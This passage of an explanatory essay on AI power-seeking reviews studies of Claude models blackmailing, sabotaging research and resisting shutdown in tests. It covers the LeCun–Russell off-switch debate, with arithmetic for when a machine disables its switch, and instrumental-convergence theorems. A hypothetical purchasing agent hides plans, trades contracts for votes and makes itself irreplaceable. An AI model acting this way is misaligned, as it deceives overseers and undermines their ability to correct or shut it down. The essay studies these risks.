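Kutasov and colleagues think the models misbehaved because most of their safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. In their view, a model acting as an agent treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

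They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. The model's average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1 per cent.

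A set of conversations one twenty-eighth the size did just as well. In these, a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. The model trained on them also did better in a broader check for misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19 per cent.

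In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues also describe training that failed to carry over to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing after training on artificial temptations similar to the test. But in situations very different from those in its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the broader methods.

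Lindsey, from the same company, gave a less encouraging view in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it harder to find out why they misbehave.

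The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found some methods that carry over unusually well, while Lindsey describes what often happens. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found one reason results vary so much. Two models with identical fine-tuning can end up with different values if they were previously trained on different documents about how they should behave, so examples of good behaviour don't alone determine what a model learns from them.

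Training can also reduce some specific faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods still worked on a new test and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But researchers already knew how to measure all ten problems, and a city might not discover how its AI agent misuses power until the agent has already misused it.

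### Can developers build in deference?

These results partly support LeCun's hope that AI assistants will have hardwired drives to submit. Developers can make a model much more deferential without training it on every temptation it might face. But "hardwired" implies that the model would defer in every situation, and training has not achieved that. LeCun may mean a different design with guardrails built in from the start, which none of these experiments tested.

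The situations that matter most are also the hardest to train for. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls situations in which an AI could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs." Developers can safely test the purchasing agent with pretend money and a pretend council. But they need it to remain deferential when it controls the real budget, and they can't safely check that by trial and error. The tests help only if the agent would behave the same way with the real budget.

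A model may also learn what the Assistant should believe without fully adopting those beliefs. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Even Claude Opus 4.5 showed this gap.

AI systems also have to defer to the right people. In the Diplomacy experiments, a fake administrator's command changed other players' allegiances. A dishonest supplier could easily control a purchasing agent that defers to anyone who sounds senior.

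### Telling imitation from calculation

An AI agent could deceive the council because it is imitating a schemer or because it has calculated that deception would help with its task, and its explanation may not show which. In one blackmail test, the model reasoned that it had to act because shutdown would stop it from serving American interests. This looks like calculation, but machines in stories about AI often reason this way, so the model may have imitated the reasoning as well as the behavior.

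Changing either the story or the payoffs while keeping the other fixed is more informative. With the earlier payoffs, deception was worthwhile for the purchasing agent only if its chance of success was above about 90 per cent. The table shows what each explanation predicts for an agent that has just deceived the committee when its chance of success was 95 per cent.

| Change to the situation | If the agent was imitating | If the agent was calculating |
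|---|---|---|
| The emails read less like a thriller | It deceives less | It deceives as before |
| The chance of success falls to 80 per cent | It probably still deceives | It stops |
| Every delivery will be on time anyway | It may still deceive | It stops |
| Only an obscure method would work | It rarely finds it | It looks for it and uses it |

By this standard, the existing evidence leans towards imitation. Changing an AI's name or calling a world a game altered some models' behaviour, even though the energy and goals at stake stayed the same. The success of the stories about well-behaved AIs is weaker evidence for imitation, because the stories may have made blackmail itself less acceptable to the model, and a calculating agent would also weigh that against blackmailing someone.

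Giving a model more time to think might also help show whether it has calculated that survival is useful, since careful calculation should improve with time. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models how they felt about being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 per cent. For OpenAI's o3, the share rose slightly, from 72 to 76 per cent. When Claude reasoned for longer, its answers were more emotional and it often questioned whether its preference was real, which looks more like exploring a character than calculating the usefulness of survival. But the models were only answering a questionnaire, and their answers had no consequences.

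The two explanations can both be true. A model that plays a schemer convincingly will weigh the odds as that character would, so it could get its ambition from imitation and its plan from calculation. Imitation may also become less important as developers use more reinforcement learning. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without copying human games, so an AI can learn to pursue a goal without imitating anyone. Marks and colleagues think more reinforcement learning could make their account less useful, though they did not notice this in 2025, when such training grew substantially.

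If imitation is the main problem, developers can change the characters that a model learns from and avoid prompts that invite it to play a villain. These changes would do little to stop an agent that deceives the council because deception actually helps it get more deliveries made on time. The city would need to change that agent's incentives, for instance with independent audits and a second signature on large contracts. Those controls would help less against an agent playing a resentful employee, who might sabotage the city's contracts even with nothing to gain.

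## Why might an AI with no wish for power seek it anyway?

A purchasing agent that doesn't care about rank could still want a bigger budget, because it would get more deliveries made. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that this kind of reasoning would shape sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. He called the resulting tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

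In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagined a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It can't win games if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to stop them. Extra computers would help it play, so it has a reason to break into other people's machines. It would try to improve its own program, since one improvement helps in every later game. But it would take care not to change its goal by accident, because it would win less chess if it came to prefer draughts.

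The robot's goal also affects whether it would tamper with its own win counter. If it wanted a high number on the counter, it could raise the number without playing, but if it wanted actual wins, it would have a reason to keep the counter accurate.

### Bostrom's five instrumental goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence. He discussed five instrumental goals that many intelligent agents would likely share, and gave exceptions to each.

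| Instrumental goal | Why it helps with most final goals | When it helps less |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | An exact copy could do the work instead |
| Keeping the same final goals | A later version with other goals would work for those | Changing a goal would win the trust of others |
| Better reasoning and knowledge | Better decisions are more likely to succeed | Good advice is available, or learning costs too much |
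| Better technology | The same inputs produce more | Installing it and learning to use it cost more than it saves |
| More resources | Almost any project needs matter, energy or computing power | They are expensive to get, or rivals already hold them |

Bostrom thought "drive" was a misleading word for these goals because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to file one. He also warned that the thesis predicts which instrumental goals an agent will have, but not what it will do to achieve them.

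Bostrom combined it with a second thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Pinker, Zador and LeCun also separate intelligence from goals, but they find this more reassuring than Bostrom does. He argues that a harmless goal does not guarantee harmless behaviour, because a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi could always use more computers and would have a reason to remove anyone who might switch it off.

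### Fetching the coffee

LeCun and Russell argued about this in public in 2019, after LeCun posted on Facebook an essay he had written with Zador. The forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange, which began when a reader, Elliot Olds, complained that LeCun had never addressed the argument that power and survival are useful for almost any goal.

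Russell supported Olds with a simple model. In it, a machine is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person nearby will switch it off, and the machine has a button that disables that person. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that this result doesn't require the machine to have hatred, a survival instinct or a desire for power.

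LeCun replied that the machine would stop trying to survive once it had delivered the coffee. He thought people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and incompetent to leave themselves no way to add more later. If the safeguards failed, people could physically attack the machine or build a second one solely to stop it. He compared Russell's worry to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, when nobody would build such a car.

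Zador doubted that disabling people would be the best plan in practice, because they might retaliate. He argued that a robot too powerful to be threatened by retaliation would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid.

### When would the machine disable its switch?

Suppose the machine gets a utility of 1 from fetching the coffee, the chance that someone will switch it off first is *p*, and disabling the switch reduces its utility by *c*. Its expected utility is 1 − *p* if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − *c* if it disables the switch. It therefore disables the switch when *p* is greater than *c*.

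Russell's model sets *c*, the penalty for disabling the off switch, at zero, so any risk of being switched off is enough to make the machine disable it. LeCun's safeguards amount to raising *c*. With a penalty of 0.1, the machine leaves the switch alone unless the risk is above 10 per cent.

However, the penalty has to grow with the value of the task. If the task is worth *V* and the penalty is *c*, the machine disables the switch when the risk *p* is greater than *c*/*V*. For a task worth 100, a penalty of 0.1 deters it only while the risk is below 0.001.

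Zador's point about retaliation adds a term to the threshold. If an attempt to disable the switch works with probability *s*, and the machine gets no coffee when the attempt fails, the threshold becomes (1 − *s*) + *c*/*V*.

| Value of the task | Penalty | Chance that the attempt works | Machine disables the switch if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 |
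| 100 | 0.1 | 100% | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 80% | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 80% | 0.201 |

A fixed penalty loses its effect as the task becomes more valuable, but the risk of failure does not. Guards, auditors and LeCun's second machine therefore still deter an agent when the task is very valuable. They deter it less as it becomes more capable, because its attempts are more likely to succeed.

So Russell is right that a machine can resist being switched off without a survival instinct, and LeCun is right that this depends on the objective its designers give it. The numbers don't show how hard it is to choose a large enough penalty before knowing what tasks the machine will have.

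### Can designers add enough safeguards?

One way to avoid choosing a number is to make the safeguard absolute, so that no task is valuable enough to justify breaking it. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), a blog post, quotes one such proposal for "objective-driven AI", a design in which the system can only pursue the goals people give it, within safety guardrails.

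Designers would still have to write guardrails that cover everything they care about. A rule against touching the switch does not forbid telling the switch's owner that it is broken. Omohundro expected intelligent systems to treat such barriers as problems to solve. A system averse to changing its own code, for instance, might build another program to run the changed version. In the Facebook exchange, Richard Mallah added that there are too many caveats to write into an objective, and that companies have strong reasons to sell AI before it is safe enough.

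LeCun did not expect designers to foresee everything, but wanted them to correct objectives when problems appeared, as societies do with laws. He thought this would be easier with machines because engineers can modify them directly. He gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell thought the example supported his side, since a company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the story unremarkable because Facebook had noticed the bad effects and acted on them.

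Facebook's software did not try to keep its old objective, but a more capable agent might, because it would be less likely to achieve its current objective if that objective were changed. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires is somewhat biased towards preserving them. Agents that cannot resist correction are therefore the easiest to correct, but people may discover the worst mistakes only in more powerful agents. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio raised a similar concern in the exchange, writing that as agents grow more powerful, they can more easily exploit gaps in their objectives and each mistake does more harm, which leaves less time to react.

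LeCun suggested that a second AI could set the first one's objectives. He compared this to a training method in which one network produces images and another judges whether they look real. Bengio also doubted this would work. He replied that such judges tend to be biased, and that a network trained against a judge that never changes ends up producing just one kind of output.

Russell's remedy is to make the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it avoids interfering with things whose value it doesn't know. Suppose it thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the coffee is welcome, worth 1, and a 10 per cent chance that it would do harm, worth −5. If it expects its owner to use the switch only in the harmful case, leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.9 and disabling it has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the machine has a reason to keep the switch working.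 Disabling the switch would become the better choice if the machine expected its owner to mistakenly stop more than about 56 per cent of the welcome deliveries, so the remedy depends on the machine having some confidence in human judgement.

### Does the motive end with the task?

LeCun's point that the machine has no reason to survive after delivering the coffee is correct for tasks with a clear end. Bostrom described a possible exception, in which an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips makes them and then keeps gathering resources to recheck the count. But it would do this only if checking had no relevant downside, because even a small one would eventually outweigh the benefit of another check.

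Many jobs have no clear end, however. The city always needs another delivery, so its purchasing agent always has a reason to stay in its post. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, points out that persistence makes an agent useful on long projects, but extreme persistence becomes resistance to correction. The purchasing agent should work around a closed road but accept an order to stop, although both delay its deliveries.

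LeCun also thought instrumental goals were much weaker than built-in ones, because otherwise orangutans would dominate one another more. In the coffee example, removing the risk of shutdown is worth *pV*, the probability of shutdown times the value of getting the coffee, so the motive is weak when the risk is small and the task unimportant. But it can become as strong as the built-in goal it serves, because when the risk is high enough, the machine has to prevent shutdown to get the coffee at all.

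### From the off switch to the council

Zador compared the murderous coffee robot to solving *X* + *Y* = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not natural. Violence would be just as odd a choice for the city's purchasing agent, because the council committee decides by vote whether to shut it off, and there are easier ways to influence a vote.

Suppose five councillors decide each year whether to renew the agent's contract, and three votes are enough. If each councillor independently has a 60 per cent chance of voting to renew, the agent has a 68 per cent chance of keeping its job. One guaranteed vote raises that to 82 per cent, two raise it to 94 per cent, and three make renewal certain. An agent that cares only about deliveries therefore has a reason to want allies, provided it expects to deliver more than whatever would replace it.

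The AI could win those allies without seeking power, by doing its job well. Sending contracts to a councillor's district to win support would be power-seeking, and the AI would have a reason to hide such a plan, because a councillor who knew about it might vote the other way. The AI could also make itself hard to replace, for instance by keeping the only complete record of what each supplier had agreed to, so that the council would depend on it even if nobody liked it.

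These methods are political because the agent's success depends on what other people decide. The machine in the coffee example has to get past one person, but the purchasing agent has to keep the cooperation of councillors, clerks and suppliers for years, and if it secretly betrayed one of them, it could lose the cooperation of the others. Instrumental reasoning can therefore also favour honesty. Bostrom notes that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would make deals with it.

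An AI might also have reason to acquire less attractive goals. In his talk, Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent could give itself a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would leave it worse off, and let its rivals know so that they would be less likely to harm it. A machine that began with no human passions could therefore acquire one because it was useful in politics.

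Wanting power only as a means to a goal has limits that an urge to dominate lacks. If the agent needs three votes and is certain of them, it gains nothing from a fourth, although it might want a spare if it doubted someone's loyalty. If the city offered to replace it with a faster system that had the same goal, it should welcome the replacement. But its good behaviour can also end abruptly, because, as Bostrom warns, an agent may cooperate only while that serves its goal and turn on people when its situation changes.

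### Must a capable agent be consistent?

All these calculations assume that the agent has a stable goal and pursues it consistently. Omohundro expects this because an inconsistent agent loses resources and gains nothing. If the purchasing agent preferred supplier A to B, B to C and C to A, and would pay 100 dollars for each switch, three switches would bring it back to its first supplier 300 dollars poorer.

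Competitors can exploit such weaknesses, which puts pressure on people, firms and animals to become more consistent. Omohundro thought a self-improving AI would also remove weaknesses that nobody had yet exploited, as long as doing so didn't take too many resources.

Bostrom is more cautious. He argues that an agent loses little by being inconsistent, and saves the effort of correcting itself, if it refuses to bet or doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit it. Tarsney assumes that agents maximise expected utility, but calls this a substantive assumption. He is sceptical of the argument that training would eliminate every other kind of agent, and cites critical appraisals by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Adam Bales.

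We also can't infer what an agent wants from the fact that it is consistent. The traveller who circles between three cities loses nothing if she enjoys driving. An agent whose only goal was to be switched off would be consistent and would never resist shutdown. The argument that inconsistent agents can be exploited can show at most that capable agents will pursue their goals efficiently. We can predict that they will seek power only if we also assume that power would help them achieve those goals.

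Omohundro cites as evidence that some humans want to improve themselves, but *AI prediction case study 5* observes that others don't, and that many reject high-powered careers. His argument therefore requires either that advanced AI systems would have different motives from these people, or that the same people would develop the drives he describes if they became superintelligent.

### Do stronger models fail in pursuit of a goal?

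In 2026, researchers tried to measure whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split each model's errors into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which differs between attempts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the purchasing agent forecasts delivery dates. If its forecasts are always three days too early, their squared bias is 9 and their variance is 0. If half are three days early and half are three days late, the squared bias is 0 and the variance is 9. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, so the agent scores 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. An agent that consistently worked towards the wrong goal would have a low score.

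Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Because harder questions take longer, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning were more incoherent, though about equally accurate. When asked about its own disconnection, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every attempt, which would be surprising if it had a fixed wish to survive.

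Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest ones, they were about as coherent as smaller models or less so, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

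They conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. This inconsistency would make an AI less reliable on long projects, but it would also make a long campaign for power less likely to succeed.

The blogger RobertM (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that this technical meaning of "incoherence" is very different from the ordinary one. A model can become more incoherent in the technical sense while becoming much more reliable. For example, if an agent's bias² fell from 5 to 0.1 and its variance from 4 to 0.9, its total error would fall from 9 to 1, but its error-incoherence would rise from 44 to 90 per cent.

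In the comments on RobertM's post, members of the research team agreed that the word had caused confusion and that they had overstated some implications for superintelligence. One of them still defended the main result, and argued that an AI's secret plan would show up as bias because the AI would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. But an AI with such a plan could still answer every science question correctly, and then the test would have no errors to classify.

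There is also a dispute about why longer reasoning goes with more variance. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more answers look plausible than a short one can. If so, the pattern would come from the questions and be weak evidence about the models.

Even an erratic agent can be dangerous if it is capable enough. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's suggestion that the capability an agent brings to a goal is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. On an arbitrary scale, an agent with a capability of 10 that wastes half of it would still beat a fully coherent rival with a capability of 4.

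For long plans, the total error rate matters more than its division into bias and variance. Suppose a scheme to win over a committee takes 50 steps, and one mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time succeeds in 8 per cent of attempts. If it gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it succeeds in 61 per cent of attempts, and at 99.9 per cent it succeeds in 95 per cent. Developers are working hard to reduce total error.

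The study also used tasks with clear right answers, where Hägele and colleagues believe the training objective was close to the intended one. They expect bias to dominate in capable models trained towards the wrong objective. Russell said Facebook had made this mistake by training for clicks. A city could do the same by rewarding its purchasing agent only for on-time deliveries. The better the agent became at its job, the more consistently it would neglect everything the city forgot to reward, such as being honest with the council.

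## Do the mathematical results show that most agents seek power?

Russell's coffee machine is a single example, with one goal and one off switch. Anyone who claims that most agents would behave like it has to decide which agents to count and how to count them. Several researchers have tried to do this, but their theorems are narrower than the claim that "most agents seek power".

In the simplest case, an agent can either shut itself down for good or go to one of three other end states, A, B and C, where it would also stay forever. Nobody knows what it values, so we treat the values of the four end states as independent random numbers from the same distribution. Each is then equally likely to have the highest value, so the chance that the best one is A, B or C is 3/4. Most such agents therefore avoid shutdown, even though their values were not biased against it. With 99 other end states instead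 of three, 99 per cent of agents would avoid it.

### Power as average achievable value

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) builds a general theory from this idea using Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent is in one of a finite number of states, and its action determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function *R* gives every state a number. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward by γ for every step the agent has to wait for it, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. An optimal agent maximizes its expected total discounted reward.

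They define the power of a state as the reward that an optimal agent could collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the largest total discounted reward an agent with reward function *R* can collect starting from state *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can no longer affect which state it starts in. The factor in front turns the total into a reward per step.

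If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, because it can only get the reward for being shut down, which averages 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random numbers. With three states, the average rises to 3/4.

### What "most" means

Turner and colleagues count relabellings so that their result doesn't depend on a particular distribution of rewards. Any four different values, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest value in six of these assignments, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18.

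The proof swaps the values of shutdown and A, which turns every assignment where shutdown is best into one where A is best. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so at least as many assignments favour A as favour shutdown. The same is true of B and C.

The general theorem applies when two actions lead to separate sets of options and one set contains a relabelled copy of the other. Among the relabelled versions of any reward function, at least as many then favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out, so a patient optimal agent tends to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying away from the nearest ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

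How often the agent avoids shutdown depends on how patient it is. Suppose it has to pass through a corridor to reach A, B and C. A very impatient agent compares only shutdown and the corridor, its two possible next states, and is equally likely to prefer either. A very patient agent gives the corridor almost no weight and compares shutdown with A, B and C, so it avoids shutdown three times in four.

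Turner and colleagues prove that optimal agents don't always seek power, even though power in this sense is the ability to collect reward. Suppose an agent can take one of two roads. The first leads to a town where it can settle or drive on to a junction, and the second goes straight to the junction, which leads to two more towns. The first road leaves three places to settle, with a power of 3/4, while the second leaves two, with a power of 2/3. But the second road is the quicker way to the other two towns, so a patient agent takes the first only if it likes the first town best, which happens one time in three.

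The theorem also covers harmless behaviour. A robot in a room with a vase tends not to smash it at once, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that patient optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others. They also note that trained systems are rarely optimal and rarely see the whole state of the world.

### Agents that are not optimal

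The later theorem in Turner and Tadepalli (2022), *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, applies to any decision procedure that people can redirect by changing a setting, such as its reward function, even if the procedure is not optimal. Suppose every setting that leads the procedure to outcome set *A* has *n* relabelled versions that lead it to set *B* instead, and no two settings share a version. Then at least *n* times as many settings favour *B* as favour *A*. In the example with four end states, *n* is 3, so of the settings that favour either side, at least three-quarters favour staying on.

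Their main example is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple. An early algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could send it elsewhere. A better algorithm might find both a key in the first room and a sword three rooms away. Programmers could then make the agent stay by rewarding the key more, or leave by rewarding the sword more. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be easier to redirect in this way and will therefore produce stronger tendencies to seek power. Customers also want this flexibility because it lets them give one system many different jobs.

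The result depends on whether the procedure assigns values to outcomes or to actions. Suppose the player has five possible moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. If the procedure assigns random values to the moves, the player picks one of the other four 80 per cent of the time and dies. If it assigns them to the outcomes, the player usually climbs down.

Turner and Tadepalli also show that a procedure with no goals can "seek" power in the sense used in these theorems. A procedure that picks an outcome at random, whatever its settings, satisfies their condition too. It ends up alive more often than dead only because it is alive in more of the possible outcomes. The theorems therefore can't show that agents want power, though they can show which outcomes a large group of different goals would tend to favor.

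### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks whether such theorems support the argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity. He takes the argument from Carlsmith and restates it as six claims about the years up to 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
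3. It will be much harder to build aligned agents than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost all its power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth claims. If power helps with almost any goal, few useful goals are safe and many misaligned agents will seek power. Thorstad argues that this reasoning conflates three claims of very different strength. The examples in the table apply those three claims to the city's purchasing agent.

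| Claim | What it would mean for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Goal realization: some things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals | A higher signing limit would get more deliveries made |
| Goal pursuit: a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things | The agent tries to get a higher limit, even though it also cares about the rules |
| Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity if they succeeded | The agent tries to control everyone who could ever interrupt a delivery |

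Agents usually have several goals, so they may not pursue something just because it would be useful for one of those goals. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Gallow makes a similar point about becoming a billionaire, which would help with many aims but take more time than it is worth to him. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, thinks that even the claim about usefulness needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The formal results avoid that question by ranking options by expected utility.

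Misalignment alone is not enough for catastrophe either. An agent that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it would not disempower anyone. According to Thorstad, the argument depends on agents that give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that value some other goal so highly that it outweighs everything else. He accepts that training can go wrong. One simulated agent, whose reward depended on how few dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. But these systems were very simple. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cure for cancer, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

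GPT-4o's refusal shows that a model can recognise a monstrous plan, but an agent with tools might not always act on that knowledge. Claude models misbehaved in the blackmail tests despite their safety training. Still, a few cases of blackmail don't show that AI systems would try to rule everyone, and Thorstad is right that the catastrophic claim needs its own argument.

However, an AI system can be a strategic political actor without having catastrophic ambitions. A purchasing agent that only trades contracts for votes would qualify. Thorstad's argument is therefore stronger against the prediction that AI will disempower humans than against the prediction that AI agents will sometimes act as strategic political actors.

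### Dreamland and the old lady

Thorstad has three objections to using the theorem of Turner and colleagues in the argument about catastrophe, one of which he calls premise shifting. The theorem is about avoiding shutdown, so it helps explain why people might fail to stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why the agent would try. An agent that wants to save the whales also has more power, in the theorem's sense, when it stays on. Thorstad allows that the theorem would explain the attempt if agents had to disempower all of humanity to avoid shutdown, but Turner and colleagues don't argue that they would have to.

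Another objection is that the threat may be easy to remove. Designers could replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If agents with random values could settle in any of 27 dream states or in A, B or C, 90 per cent of them would choose Dreamland. Someone who trusts the counting argument should conclude that designers can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland.

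A defender could reply that any sensible agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but accepting it means giving up the counting argument. If 27 states can matter no more than one, we can't infer much about how agents will treat shutdown from the fact that it is a single state.

The purchasing agent cares whether clinics get their supplies, and counting sheep is as bad for that goal as being switched off. It therefore has a reason to avoid both, but the reason comes from the content of its goal, which a count of states leaves out. Omohundro's informal argument also withstands Dreamland, because it starts from a goal such as winning at chess and not from a count.

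Thorstad's remaining objection is that relabelled values don't influence anyone's behaviour. Suppose he can help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign those numbers to the four acts, 18 make some crime the best choice. This doesn't mean he came close to being a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list would not make him more dangerous. His upbringing and his capacity to learn right from wrong made some assignments far more likely than others. Thorstad expects the same of an AI that can learn values and has reasonably good, though imperfect, training.

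### What random desires favour

Gallow grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent he calls Sia has random desires, and asks what she would choose. In a single decision between two options, with no later choices to consider, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the options are. But in more complicated decisions, he finds three tendencies.

Sia tends to choose options that leave less to chance. Suppose one option has a certain outcome and two others are coin tosses between different outcomes. If the values of all five outcomes are drawn independently from the same bell curve, she picks the certain option about 37 per cent of the time and each coin toss about 32 per cent. The expected utility of a coin toss is the average of two values, so it is less likely to be very high.

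She also tends to keep her desires. Suppose that if she keeps them, she will later choose whichever of two prizes she likes better, but if she changes them, she will take the first prize. She may also care about the change itself. Keeping her desires is then worth the higher of two random values and changing them is worth another random value, so she keeps them two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and others, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow claims only that random desires favour preservation in many decisions.

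The third tendency is to choose options that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia can either take one prize today or wait and pick one of four others. She waits unless today's prize is the best of the five, so if the prizes' values are random, she waits 80 per cent of the time.

Gallow finds no general tendency towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. Becoming more intelligent may leave more to chance, because Sia can't predict what she would choose afterwards. A tendency towards having more choices can also favour risking death. Suppose she can either safely end the game or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Random desires favour playing the first round, because playing can lead to many more choices. The tendency is weaker, but still present, if she decides again at each step instead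 of committing to a complete plan at the start.

This result is compatible with that of Turner and colleagues. Staying on is attractive in their examples because it leaves many options open, and Gallow's safe option is unattractive because it leaves none. Neither result implies that Sia would get rid of people. She might even face fewer choices in a world without humans, since other agents force her to make more decisions.

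In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that more control over the future would help Sia achieve most random goals, so she would gather resources early and use them later. Gallow replied that he was "not at all confident" about what she would do in that case. His uncertainty is reasonable, because the answer depends on what she would have to give up to get the resources and what else she could do with the time.

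### Four ways to rank positions by power

Tarsney defends part of the convergence thesis against Gallow and against an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. His framework is more general than Turner and colleagues' because it doesn't assume that agents collect rewards over time. In it, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. At any point, the agent has a set of lotteries available, each of which gives a probability for every outcome.

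Tarsney uses "random agent" to mean an agent that maximises expected utility when we have no information about which outcomes it prefers. Any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as one with the same values in a different order. No region of possible values is ruled out, and the agent almost certainly cares about something. Tarsney then defines four ways in which one position can give more power than another.

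| Ranking | The more powerful position | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Offers every lottery the other position offers, and more | More than half the time |
| Interiority | Extends the other position's lotteries in every direction | Always, except with probability zero |
| Permuted inclusion | Would satisfy inclusion if some outcomes in the other position traded places | At least half the time |
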